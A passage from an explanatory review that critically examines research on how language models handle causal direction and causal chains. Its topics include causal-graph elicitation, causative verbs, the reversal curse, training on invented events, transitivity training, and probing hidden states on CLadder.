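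The older GPT-3.5 made about 25 errors on the Asia graph, far more than indirect effects can explain. On the burglar-alarm graph, called Earthquake, a perfect expert who reported indirect effects would add four false links, one from each of the two triggers to each of the two phone calls. GPT-4o added only two. It may have accounted for the alarm as the intermediate step, or it may have reproduced this famous graph from its training data.

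### An order instead of a graph

Vashishtha and colleagues propose asking the expert only for a causal order, a list in which every cause comes before its effects, such as smoking, lung damage, respiratory disease. The list is the same whether or not smoking also has a direct effect on disease. They score it by counting the true links that run backwards in the list, and they prove that a perfect expert asked about pairs of variables always scores zero. But in their simulations with six variables, graphs with a perfect order still differed from the true graph by as many as 14 links.

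Once a language model has given the causal order of the variables, data can show whether an effect is direct. In the rainfall example, the order is rainfall, wetness, braking distance. The partial correlation of rainfall and braking distance given wetness then shows whether rainfall also affects braking distance directly. Combining the two sources helps because it is hard to infer direction from data, or to tell whether an effect is direct by asking a model about only two variables.

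A causal order also helps to estimate the size of an effect. If there are no hidden common causes, one can adjust for every variable that comes before the cause in that order. For instance, to measure how lung damage affects respiratory disease, one would compare people with the same smoking history.

The results were mixed. With 10,000 rows of data from the Asia graph, the PC algorithm alone got an average of 1.5 links backwards, and adding the language model's order reduced this to zero. On a graph of neuropathic pain, PC got 10 links backwards with or without the order. Another algorithm, CaMML, improved from 3 backward links to 1 with the order.

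Placing pollution before shortness of breath in an order implies only that there is no causal path from shortness of breath to pollution, because unrelated variables also have to go somewhere in the list. The researchers write that it implies some causal path from pollution to shortness of breath, but this doesn't follow from their own definition. A model that produces a perfect order could therefore be completely unable to tell direct causes from indirect ones.

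### Asking about three variables at once

Real models also make mistakes, and their answers about pairs can form loops. On Child, a medical graph with 20 variables, GPT-4's answers produced more than 10,000 loops. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore ask about three variables at a time:

1. The model draws a small graph without loops for every group of three variables.
2. For each pair, a majority vote across the groups decides between the two directions and no link.
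3. A stronger expert settles ties.
4. A program removes uncertain links to break any remaining loops, then reads off the order.

The smoking example has only one group. The question includes lung damage, so a perfect expert draws the two true links and no others. In larger graphs, voting can bring false links back. In the chain A → B → C → D → E, the pair A and C appears in three groups, with B, D or E as the third variable. Only B lies between A and C, so the perfect expert correctly draws A → C in the other two groups, and the false link wins by two votes to one. B → D and C → E survive in the same way, which leaves three of the six false links that questions about pairs would produce.

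With GPT-3.5, the method cut wrong links on Child from 177 to 28, and only one true link ran backwards in the order. Vashishtha and colleagues also report that two small models, Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B, did better with triples than GPT-4 did with pairs. But GPT-4 broke ties for the small models, and the method removes loops by design, while the comparison method did not.

Fifteen people with some scientific training but no background in causality also answered both kinds of question. On Earthquake, their average number of wrong links fell from 4.67 with pairs to 1.67 with triples. On Cancer, a graph of the same shape, it fell from 4.33 to 3.67. Ties in the triples were settled using the true graph, which gave that method an advantage. With pairs, they did almost as well as a perfect expert, who would have made four errors on each graph.

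Naming a third variable does not always help. In *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, the share of GPT-4o's links that were correct fell from 67% to 46% on Earthquake and from 42% to 30% on Asia when it was given triples of variables instead of pairs.

### Finding the middle of a chain

*ClimateCause* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) explicitly tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on causal chains. Two linguists marked the causal links in 75 statements from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. GPT-5.1 then had to identify which events belonged to a causal chain, meaning a path of at least three events, and whether each came at the start, in the middle or at the end. Of the 512 events, 115 belonged to a chain.

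Given a statement and a list of its events, GPT-5.1 found 79% of the chain members, but only 34% of the events it named were members. A model that named every event would have found all the members, and 22% of the events it named would have been correct. Given the graph itself, GPT-5.1 found 93% of the members, and 56% of the events it named were correct. Even then, only half of the events it placed in the middle of a chain belonged there.

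The model rarely confused the start of a chain with its end, so direction was not the main difficulty. More often, it treated events outside any chain as members of one. In 37 of the 45 statements without a chain, it named only one or two events as members under at least one version of the prompt, although a chain needs three. This looks more like a misunderstanding of the definition than a failure to read the links, since anyone with the graph can find a chain by following two arrows. Precision also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. In *CausalDS*, the newest models recovered near-perfect graphs from stories, which also suggests that reading the arrows is not the problem.

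### "Stopped the car" and "caused the car to stop"

A sentence can imply an intermediate variable without naming one. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he pressed the brake, while "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests something less direct, such as jumping in front of it. Linguists call the first form a lexical causative, because one verb expresses both the causing and the result, and the second a periphrastic causative, because it uses a separate verb for the causing.

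In a 2003 experiment by the psychologist Phillip Wolff, people described events in which one thing acted on another directly or through something else. For example, Sara might push a door open, or open a window and let the breeze move the door. People used the lexical form for about 58% of direct events and 5% of indirect ones, and the periphrastic form for about 38% and 85%.

In the experiment described in *What Language Might Tell Us About the Perception of Cause*, people watched animations of marbles hitting one another. Physical contact determined which form people chose when the causers were inanimate, but other factors, possibly intention, mattered when the causers were animate.

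Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, tested whether language models draw the same distinction. They presented each item as natural language inference, a standard task in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They combined 15 verbs with three contexts each and added some classic examples, for a total of 188 items. The expected answers were:

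| Premise | "… in a normal, direct way" | "… in an unusual or indirect way" |
|---|---|---|
| The chef melted the butter. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| The chef caused the butter to melt. | Contradiction | Entailment |

Three older models trained for this task almost never gave the expected answer. DeBERTa and BART scored 0%, and RoBERTa got 5 of the 188 items right. DeBERTa answered "neutral" every time.

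Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, also answered "neutral" to every item when Butnaru and colleagues asked the plain question. When they told it to reason first and consider what a speaker would typically imply by the wording, it got 21.8% right, and most of those correct answers were on items where the expected answer was entailment. When they explained the principle that unusual wording implies an unusual event, and gave Larry and the car as an example, it got all 188 right.

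Butnaru and colleagues suggest that Gemini had already learned the principle but did not apply it unless told. The perfect score is weak evidence for that. Once the prompt states the rule, a model only has to check for "caused" in the first sentence and "normal" or "unusual" in the second, which a short program could also do. The prompt also revealed the answers to the items about Larry and the car. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned the rule from the prompt and propose testing whether it transfers to other kinds of unusual wording.

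### A probe that detected syntax

A model could encode the difference between the two forms internally even if it always answered "neutral". To check this, Butnaru and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict information from a model's internal activations, on DeBERTa's activations for a special token at the start of each sentence. In layers 4 to 11 of 24, the probes distinguished "The chef melted the butter" from "The chef caused the butter to melt" with 100% accuracy. At the input, where the token's activations don't yet contain information from the rest of the sentence, their accuracy was 50%, the level expected by chance.

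This seemed to show that DeBERTa represented the two kinds of causation but did not use the distinction in its answers. The researchers then replaced "caused" with verbs such as "wanted", "watched" and "expected". "The chef wanted the butter to melt" has the same grammatical structure as the periphrastic sentence but does not mean that the chef caused anything. Probes distinguished these sentences from the lexical ones with 87.5% to 97.5% accuracy, so the original probes had probably detected mainly the extra clause.

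In layer 4, accuracy was 100% for the causal sentences but 87.5% for the controls, so this layer may contain some information specific to causation. That information may not be about directness, because a probe could get the same result by detecting the word "caused".

In another test, the researchers compared 30 periphrastic sentences with descriptions of direct and indirect actions. In 29 cases, DeBERTa's representation of the sentence was closer to the direct description. For example, "Larry caused the car to stop" was closer to a sentence about pressing the brake than to one about throwing an obstacle onto the road. They conclude that the model groups the sentences incorrectly. But the indirect description in the example is longer and mentions an obstacle and a road, which could make it less similar for reasons unrelated to causation. The comparison also lacks a baseline, such as "Larry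 stopped the car." If that sentence were even closer to the one about the brake, the model would be making the right distinction. Almost all the similarities were about 0.999, so the differences were tiny.

### Whether "neutral" is a fair answer

Under the usual rules of the inference task, "neutral" is a reasonable answer to every item. Larry could have stopped the car with the handbrake, which is direct but unusual. He could also have pressed the brake as usual, though "caused it to stop" would be an odd way to describe that.

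The expected answers cannot all be strict entailments and contradictions. According to *Direct Causation* (2020), "Sam killed Lee" entails "Sam caused Lee to die", but not the other way round. By the same reasoning, if Larry stopped the car, he caused it to stop. In the answer key, causing the car to stop contradicts stopping it in a normal, direct way. Stopping the car would then have to contradict stopping it in a normal, direct way too, but the key marks this as an entailment.

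The expected answers make sense only as implicatures, which are suggestions that a speaker can take back. *Manner implicatures in large language models* (Cong, 2024) distinguishes them from entailments, which a speaker cannot take back without contradiction. For example, "Larry caused the car to stop, simply by pressing the brake" is clumsy but consistent. Butnaru and colleagues note that "neutral" may be correct for a task about literal meaning, and that their labels come from theory rather than human judgments.

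Wolff's figures also support the answer key more strongly for the lexical form than for the periphrastic form. If direct and indirect events are equally common, a listener who hears the lexical form can be 0.58/(0.58 + 0.05), or about 92%, sure that the event was direct. Hearing "caused" makes an intermediate variable more likely but doesn't establish that there is one, because the listener can be only 0.85/(0.85 + 0.38), or about 69%, sure that the event was indirect. If direct events are four times as common as indirect ones, the 69% falls to 36%, so the event was more likely direct.

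The 0% scores are therefore poor evidence that the models miss the distinction. Answering "neutral" does not show that they grasp it either, because a model could consider an indirect cause somewhat more likely after "caused" and still give the same answer for both forms.

Cong had already tested models without asking them for a verdict. She gave older open models sentences such as "The intruders caused the victims to die" and "The intruders killed the victims", each followed by one of two interpretations, that the intruders killed the victims directly or indirectly. She calculated which interpretation made the text more predictable to the model. A model passed on a pair if it preferred "indirectly" after "caused" and "directly" after "killed", which would happen 25% of the time by chance. None of the seven models passed on more than about 6% of the pairs.

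The models scored below chance because most of them preferred the same interpretation for both sentences in a pair. Llama 2 chose "directly" for both in 96% of pairs, and GPT-Neo chose "indirectly" for both in 99%. A strong preference for one word can hide a small effect of the verb, just as a tendency to answer yes can hide a model's ability to tell the two directions apart in a swapped-direction test. Measuring how much the preference for "indirectly" grows when "caused to die" replaces "killed" would remove this problem.

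## Training models on causal statements

Most of the tests so far used finished models, whose training text is rarely public. An experimenter who writes the training text can find out which sentences teach a model a causal direction. Feng and colleagues used invented words to test the simplest case, in which the training text states the causal link outright, and found that a model's accuracy rose the more often the link was stated. Other experimenters have left the causal statement out, or stated the links of a chain and then asked about its two ends. The results depend heavily on the order in which the training text mentions things, even for facts that have nothing to do with causation.

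### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people. Thirty facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty put the description first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. The researchers then tested the model with newly worded questions.

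| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. On the reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name. The result was the same for every size of GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

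The models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the failure is in recalling facts from training, not in logic. It may also affect real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. That comparison is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in training, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private people.

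*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the reversal curse to next-word prediction. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A. By Bayes' rule, a higher P(B | A) should normally mean a higher P(A | B), but the model computes the second probability from a different prompt, and the training step does not adjust it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-layer model. If the training data contain only forward facts, the weights that lead from each B back to its A stay at zero, so the correct answer ties with every wrong one.

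"A is B" says nothing about causes, but the curse matters for tests of causal direction. It means that a model may have learned less than a symmetric association. Suppose that a model has read only "X causes Y", and that it must now complete three sentences:

| What the model learned | "X causes …" | "Y is caused by …" | "Y causes …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the words | Y | a guess | a guess |
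| Symmetric association | Y | X | X (wrong) |
| Causal direction | Y | X | not X |

A model that has learned only word order will favour "X causes Y" over "Y causes X", so it can pass a swapped-direction test without representing causation. Including "Y is caused by X" in the test exposes such a model, because that sentence keeps the causal direction but reverses the word order.

### Later work on reversal

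A model can learn what relation words mean and still depend on the order in which its training text presented a fact. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For some people, the text said that A was the father of B but never that B was the son of A. Under the best conditions, the models still answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95% of the time, so they had learned how "father" and "son" relate. Accuracy dropped substantially when a question about the same fact started from B.

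Varied wording helped the models learn the relation. In one test, the prompt stated that one new person was the father of another, and the model had to complete the matching sentence about the son. With 10,000 training families, accuracy was 13.5% when each family's text had one version and 95% when it had ten.

One remedy is to train on each text both forwards and backwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact in the reversed text, and greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that more ordinary text would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of words.

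Another remedy is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried this with the invented celebrities. BERT, which reads text in both directions, answered 86% of the reversed questions correctly, and Gemma 3, a left-to-right model trained with a similar method, answered 45%. Both fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the word that the reversed question asked for. The activations for a fact also stayed far from those for its reverse. The models seem to have stored two separate facts rather than one that they could read both ways, though a linear probe could have missed a more complicated connection.

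Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right, do not always avoid the reversal curse. Zhu and colleagues did not find it in theirs, but *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports it in diffusion models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concludes from recent work that reading in both directions weakens the effect without removing it.

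Ordinary models can also reverse facts in some cases. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuned models could reverse facts that belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), models that learned to reason before answering could reverse some of Berglund and colleagues' facts, but did worse than models given the facts in the prompt.

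### Invented events without causal statements

Nitish Joshi and colleagues asked whether a model can infer a causal link that its training text never states. For *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, they made up 100 events, named event1 to event100, and a hidden graph of which caused which. A program used the graph to write 40,000 short scenarios, of which 36,000 served for training. The sentences were of three kinds:

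- Time: "event67 occurred prior to event71".
- Place: "event4 and event96 did not take place in the same location".
- Counterfactual: a question about whether event84 would still have happened without event33, followed by "yes" or "no".

They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on one or more of these kinds. They then compared the probabilities it gave to sentences saying that X causes Y, that Y causes X, and that neither causes the other.

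The first experiment used only sentences about time. In one version, the earlier event always came first in the sentence ("X preceded Y"), and in the other it always came second ("Y followed X"). Both versions describe the same sequence of events. The table shows how often the model then chose the true link, from X to Y.

| Training sentences | Tested with "X causes Y" | Tested with "Y is caused by X" |
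|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.6% | 1.9% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

Joshi and colleagues' figures suggest that the model had learned which event number tends to follow which, as in the first row of the table of learners above. They describe this result as inferring that the event mentioned first is the cause. But after reading "X preceded Y", the model also favoured "X is caused by Y", which has the same word order and the opposite meaning. It favoured that order even in sentences without any causal meaning, such as "X is related to Y". When the test sentences mixed both orders, it chose the true link only 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing. The scoring rewards learning these sequences because it uses only the probability of the last word, which is the second event's number.

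Larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, behaved the same way. But putting one training sentence in ten in the other order was enough to weaken the effect.

The order of cause and effect is much more mixed in natural text. The researchers searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for 40 well-known causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. Where both terms occurred close together, the cause came first 61% of the time. A model is therefore more likely to depend strongly on order for rare pairs, which may appear in only one order in its training text, than for the familiar pairs in most benchmarks.

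### What the events taught once the order was mixed

The researchers next wrote all the sentences in both orders and trained a separate model on each kind.

| Training text | Correct conclusion | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y does not cause X | 76.9% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither causes the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X causes Y | 28.7% | 33.3% |
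| Without X, Y would still have happened | X does not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

The first row shows that the model had a limited grasp of causal direction, since it could rule out a later event as the cause of an earlier one. But it learned nothing measurable from the counterfactuals, the only sentences that implied a cause. With larger models, results rose above chance in the last row but not in the third.

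Word order may be part of the reason here too. In the counterfactual sentences, "yes" or "no" comes after both events, so the model is trained to predict that answer from the two events. The test instead gives the model one event and the word "causes", then measures the probability of the other event. This resembles a reversed question, and a model might fail it even if it has learned which pairs go with "no".

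The models trained on time order also chose "X causes Y" more often than chance, and larger models did so more often. Joshi and colleagues call this the post hoc fallacy, which means inferring a cause from sequence alone. However, every pair in this test was a true causal link in the hidden graph. The program that wrote the scenarios also tended to put linked events in the same scenario, so the models may have responded to how often two events appeared together. Testing pairs with a stated order but no causal link would show whether the models relied on order or on co-occurrence.

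This tendency was easy to change. When the training text included explicit causal statements for some linked pairs and explicit denials for unlinked ones, the model mostly answered "no causal relation" for linked pairs whose cause the text had not stated. This answer is more cautious, but it is wrong for these pairs.

The researchers left indirect causes out of the test, so it cannot show whether the model could join two links into a chain.

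### A rule for joining links

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried to teach models the transitivity rule, that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, by training them on text that demonstrates it. They rule out cases in which two effects cancel exactly, as in the earlier rainfall example.

Each training example states every link in a causal chain, then asks whether one variable causes another. Given "A causes B" and "B causes C", the correct answer is yes to "Does A cause C?" and no to "Does C cause A?" The variables have random names of one to three characters. The researchers trained a 67-million-parameter network from scratch on about 175,000 examples with chains of three to six variables, then tested it on chains of up to 15.

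The study compared different mixtures of training text. One contained only forward chains, written from the first cause to the last effect. Another had 132,000 forward chains and 42,000 chains in which each arrow had a 50% chance of being reversed. The table gives percent accuracy for networks that encode word positions the same way, and for GPT-4 given no examples. Random guessing would score 50%.

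| Test | Forward chains only | With flipped arrows | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chain, 7 variables | 96 | 99 | 95 |
| Forward chain, 15 variables | 79 | 78 | 89 |
| Some arrows flipped, 7 variables | 65 | 97 | 98 |
| Some arrows flipped, 15 variables | 55 | 71 | 86 |
| Fully reversed chain, 3 variables | 59 | 99 | 97 |
| Fully reversed chain, 6 variables | 20 | 98 | 92 |
| Branching graph, 5 variables | 72 | 88 | 95 |
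| Branching graph, 12 variables | 62 | 68 | 86 |

A score of 20% on yes-or-no questions means the network was systematically wrong. It seems to have taken the variable mentioned first as the cause. In the reversed four-variable chain "C causes D. B causes C. A causes B.", the variables first appear in the order C, D, B, A, so this shortcut gets the direction right for C and D and wrong for the other five pairs. On reversed chains of three, four, five and six variables, it would score 33%, 17%, 10% and 7% if the questions covered all pairs equally. The network scored 59%, 26%, 22% and 20%, and a version without position encoding scored 41%, 24%, 18% and 13%. The same shortcut would score 100% on forward chains of any length, so the 79% on chains of 15 is no evidence that the network had learned the rule.

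The flipped arrows removed this shortcut, and accuracy on reversed chains of six rose to 98%. Vashishtha and colleagues say the training text contained no such chains, but they count about 12,000 in a similar mixture, and random flips would have produced some here too. This result therefore shows that a network trained on text in both orders can learn to follow the word "causes", but not that the network extended the rule to an order it had never seen.

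The longer chains are better evidence that the network can join links, because no training chain had more than six variables. On chains with some arrows flipped, accuracy was 97% at seven variables but fell to 71% at 15. The branching graphs, which had 1.4 arrows per variable, were harder. At 12 variables, the network scored only six points higher than the one trained on forward chains.

### From stated chains to natural text

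A model could get a perfect score on these tests without being able to distinguish direct causes from those that act through an intermediate variable, because the right answer is yes for both. The task is also not specific to causation. A model could learn the same answers from a list of one-way streets and questions about whether a driver can get from one place to another.

Vashishtha and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on transitivity examples, and the training transferred to a harder task, Corr2Cause, whose premises state correlations instead of causal links. The model's F1 rose from 18 to 37. It accepted 57% of the valid claims instead of 23%, while the share of invalid claims it accepted stayed at about a quarter, so it had become better at telling valid claims from invalid ones. Practice with the question format is unlikely to explain the gain, because F1 reached only 20 when the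 researchers used the same format to teach which variables are independent given others. That low score is odd, since Corr2Cause deductions start from such independencies.

Natural text is very different from these examples. It rarely states every link in a causal chain, and the links it does state may describe different situations, as in the earlier chain from bankruptcy to anger, which came from web text. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned to follow causal chains from demonstrations in its training text, but they did not test this.

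Their network also had an easier training objective than an ordinary language model, because it learned to predict only the final "yes" or "no" rather than every word. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) finds that next-word training does not teach a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to rely only on the causally relevant words before the one it predicts, whatever order the causes and effects come in. In the rainfall chain, such a model could keep using the rain to predict braking distance even when its input already includes how wet the road is. Arpit proposes a different training method that corrects this in artificial data and, as a first demonstration, in question answering.

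### Observations against interventions

A model could also learn from the results of interventions instead of from statements about causes. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested this with small networks trained on numerical records. The paper uses "causal direction" to mean the sign of an effect, which is whether raising X raises or lowers Y. Every question is about setting X, so the network never has to work out whether X or Y is the cause.

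Observations can suggest the wrong sign when a hidden variable affects both X and Y. Let Z and U be independent with variance 1, and let

X := Z + U
Y := X − 3Z

Intervening to raise X by one unit raises Y by one unit. But the covariance of X and Y is 2 − 3 = −1, so in passive observations Y tends to be lower when X is higher. Each of Xun's 50 test worlds has this combination of a negative correlation and a positive effect.

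The network receives a few records from a world and must predict Y after an intervention sets X to a given value. Xun repeats this for five values of X and fits a line to the predictions. The table shows how many of the 50 lines sloped in the right direction for three networks of 26 million parameters. The networks differed in the records they received, both in training and in the test.

| Records shown | Right sign | Nearly flat | Wrong sign |
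|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four wrong signs in the last row could be due to random variation in the records, since even a perfect line-fitting method would get about 9% of signs wrong. Training on more questions about interventions did not help a network that saw only observations. As the share of these questions rose from zero to 100%, the network got the sign right in between two and five of ten worlds, with no upward trend.

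The score of 41 out of 50 is less impressive than it looks because the effect was positive in every training and test world. A program that always predicted a rise in Y would have scored 50. Xun found signs of a bias toward predicting a rise on 50 worlds adapted from CLadder, where 27 of the effects were negative. The network trained only on interventions gave the wrong sign for 24 of those 27.

Xun then trained new networks on worlds with both positive and negative effects. On worlds like those in training, the network trained only on interventions produced slopes averaging 74% of the true ones, so it could infer the sign of an effect from the records. On the CLadder worlds, its predictions were still biased towards positive effects.

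The network that saw both kinds of record had learned to use interventions but often relied on the observations instead. When Xun removed the observations at test time, without retraining, the network got the sign right in 7 of 9 worlds. Doubling the interventions but keeping the observations did not help. The network was also less accurate when it saw more observations. Given four interventions, it was right in 31 of 37 worlds with one observation, 22 with two and 17 with four.

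## Direction inside the model and direction in its answer

A model may give a wrong answer about a causal direction because it lacks the information or because it fails to use information it holds internally. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports the second kind of failure. A simple classifier could read the causal direction from the models' internal states almost perfectly, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only about half the time. The experiments give some evidence that the states contain the direction, but they do not establish that the models fail to express it, because the researchers appear to have scored the classifier and the answers on different questions.

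### CLadder and its unusual premises

The questions come from CLadder, a program that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023 along with ready-made sets of questions. Each question describes an imaginary world, gives some probabilities and asks for a yes or no. In one example, from *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026), poverty directly affects both cholera and liking spicy food, and liking spicy food directly affects cholera. The program computes the right answer from a structural causal model.

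*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) describes three kinds of vocabulary in CLadder. Common-sense items use familiar causal links. Anti-common-sense items replace one variable with an unrelated one, so that, for example, ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs. Nonsense items use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet".

The premise states the direction of every link, and many of the questions ask about something else, such as whether an intervention makes an outcome more or less likely. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that one can answer nearly all questions about average effects by comparing the first two probabilities in the text. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, answered 87% of all questions correctly using surface features such as these numbers and certain phrases. Deleting the background and the causal graph from the questions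 lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably exploit superficial patterns. That is not certain, because a competent reader without the graph would also compare the two numbers. But if the arrows affect the answers so little, a wrong answer on CLadder is poor evidence that a model has an arrow's direction wrong.

### How the probe works

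A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates in a series of layers. The last token's state after the final layer determines the next word. A linear probe multiplies each number in a state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The probe gives one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Training the probe means choosing the weights and the constant b that best separate a set of labelled examples. This training doesn't change the language model.

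Jin and Rinard (2024) note in *Latent Causal Probing* that probing experiments are hard to design and interpret. Researchers usually take high probe accuracy as evidence that a model learned the task as a by-product of predicting text, but the probe may have learned the task from its own labelled examples, or it may rely on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. The causative-verb probe, for example, mainly detected syntax.

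Ding and Zhang proceeded in four steps:

1. They took 80 common-sense items and made two prompts from each, one asking whether c causes e and the other whether e causes c.
2. They recorded the hidden state of the last token of each prompt.
3. They fitted a probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.
4. They froze the probe and applied it to prompts made in the same way from 80 anti-common-sense items.

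Freezing the probe prevents it from learning the answers to the unusual items.

### Near-perfect probes and near-chance answers

The main comparison covers seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and one version of Mistral. The researchers later added DeepSeek-7B. The last column of the table comes from a separate check, in which some accuracies differed slightly.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Yes-or-no accuracy | Share of answers that were "yes" |
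|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 96.9% | 35.0% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.8% | 46.3% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | 50.0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.4% | 52.5% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.4% | 48.7% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 50.0% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.1% | 48.7% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 97.5% | 47.5% | 100% |

Ding and Zhang say that the stated answers revert to common sense. They contrast this with a causal parrot, which gives the right answer without any internal signal to support it. But a model that followed common sense instead of the premise would get nearly all of these items wrong, rather than half, and nearly all the common-sense items right. Qwen2.5-7B got only 53.7% of the common-sense items right. Similarly, in Yu and Zhou's tests, five models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters averaged between 51% and 62% on ordinary common-sense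 questions from CLadder, depending on the type of question.

The answers look more like a habit of saying yes or no. The published rates imply that Qwen2.5-72B said yes to 36 of the 38 questions whose correct answer was yes and to 38 of the 42 whose correct answer was no. This failure to tell the two groups apart need not involve common sense.

Larger tests also suggest that the unusual premises are not the problem. In Vamosi's comparison, GPT-4 scored 60% on anti-common-sense items and 62% on common-sense ones, and Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, scored about 85% on both. Clarke and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored 95.2% on the anti-common-sense items when it reasoned before answering. Shortcuts in CLadder may have raised that score, but the model's stated answers on these items are certainly above chance.

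### Controls on the probe

A probe might do well simply because hidden states contain thousands of numbers, enough to fit almost any labels. To check this, the researchers randomly labeled each pair of variables and trained a control probe on those labels. The control probe averaged 64% to 69% on the anti-common-sense items, about 30 to 36 points below the real probe. It could beat 50% because 13 of the 31 pairs of variables occurred in both sets of items.

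This control would detect a probe that had memorised topics. But a question and its reverse shared the same random label, so the control cannot show whether the real probe distinguishes them by causal direction or just by wording.

The researchers might also have picked whichever layer gave the best result. The main text says they chose the layer using common-sense items, while the appendix says they chose it for its accuracy on anti-common-sense items. This makes little difference, because accuracy was at least 91.9% at layers 8 and 16, which were fixed in advance.

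They also passed the states of intermediate layers directly through the model's output head, the component that normally turns the final state into probabilities for the next word. These answers were right between 50% and 58% of the time, averaging the accuracy on "yes" questions and "no" questions. So at those layers, the information the probe read was not yet in the form of a yes or no. The same gap appeared in a version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning probably did not teach the model to suppress the answer.

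### Two kinds of swap and two sets of questions

The paper describes its paired prompts in two ways. Its general definition pairs prompts that differ in words that reverse the answer, such as "cause" and "prevent" or "vaccinated" and "not vaccinated". Its description of the experiments pairs a prompt asking whether c causes e with one asking whether e causes c. Only the second kind of swap concerns causal direction, because the first changes only the sign of the effect. For example, smoking would still be the cause if it prevented cancer.

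The main experiments used the second kind. The appendix lists 80 forward and 80 reverse prompts in the probe's training data, and the researchers again describe swapping cause and effect in explaining how they removed a direction from the hidden states. The paper's running example, a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer, is therefore misleading. It changes the sign of the effect but not the direction of causation, and it does not match the anti-common-sense items that Vamosi describes, which replace a variable with an unrelated one.

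A more serious problem is that the researchers seem to have scored the probe and the yes-or-no answers on different questions. The probe accuracies fit a test of 160 prompts, forward and reverse. For example, 99.4% is 159 out of 160, and 80 prompts could not produce that figure. The yes-or-no accuracies are for 80 questions, 38 of which have the answer "yes". If those questions asked about the stated cause and effect in the forward direction, all 80 answers would be "yes", and if they included both directions, exactly half would be. So the yes-or-no answers seem to come from the original CLadder questions, and a note in the appendix labels them "original output".

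If so, the two scores, which differ by about 50 points, do not measure the same information. A model could represent every arrow correctly and still get an original CLadder question wrong because it misjudged the probabilities. A fair comparison would require asking the model each forward and reverse question, scoring its yes-or-no answers, and comparing the result with the probe's accuracy on the same prompts.

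### Removing a direction

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, researchers test whether the model uses the information by removing the relevant direction from the hidden states and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Here, a "direction" is a line through the space of possible hidden states, and removing it means setting the component along that line to zero. If the line is the first axis, for example, the state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

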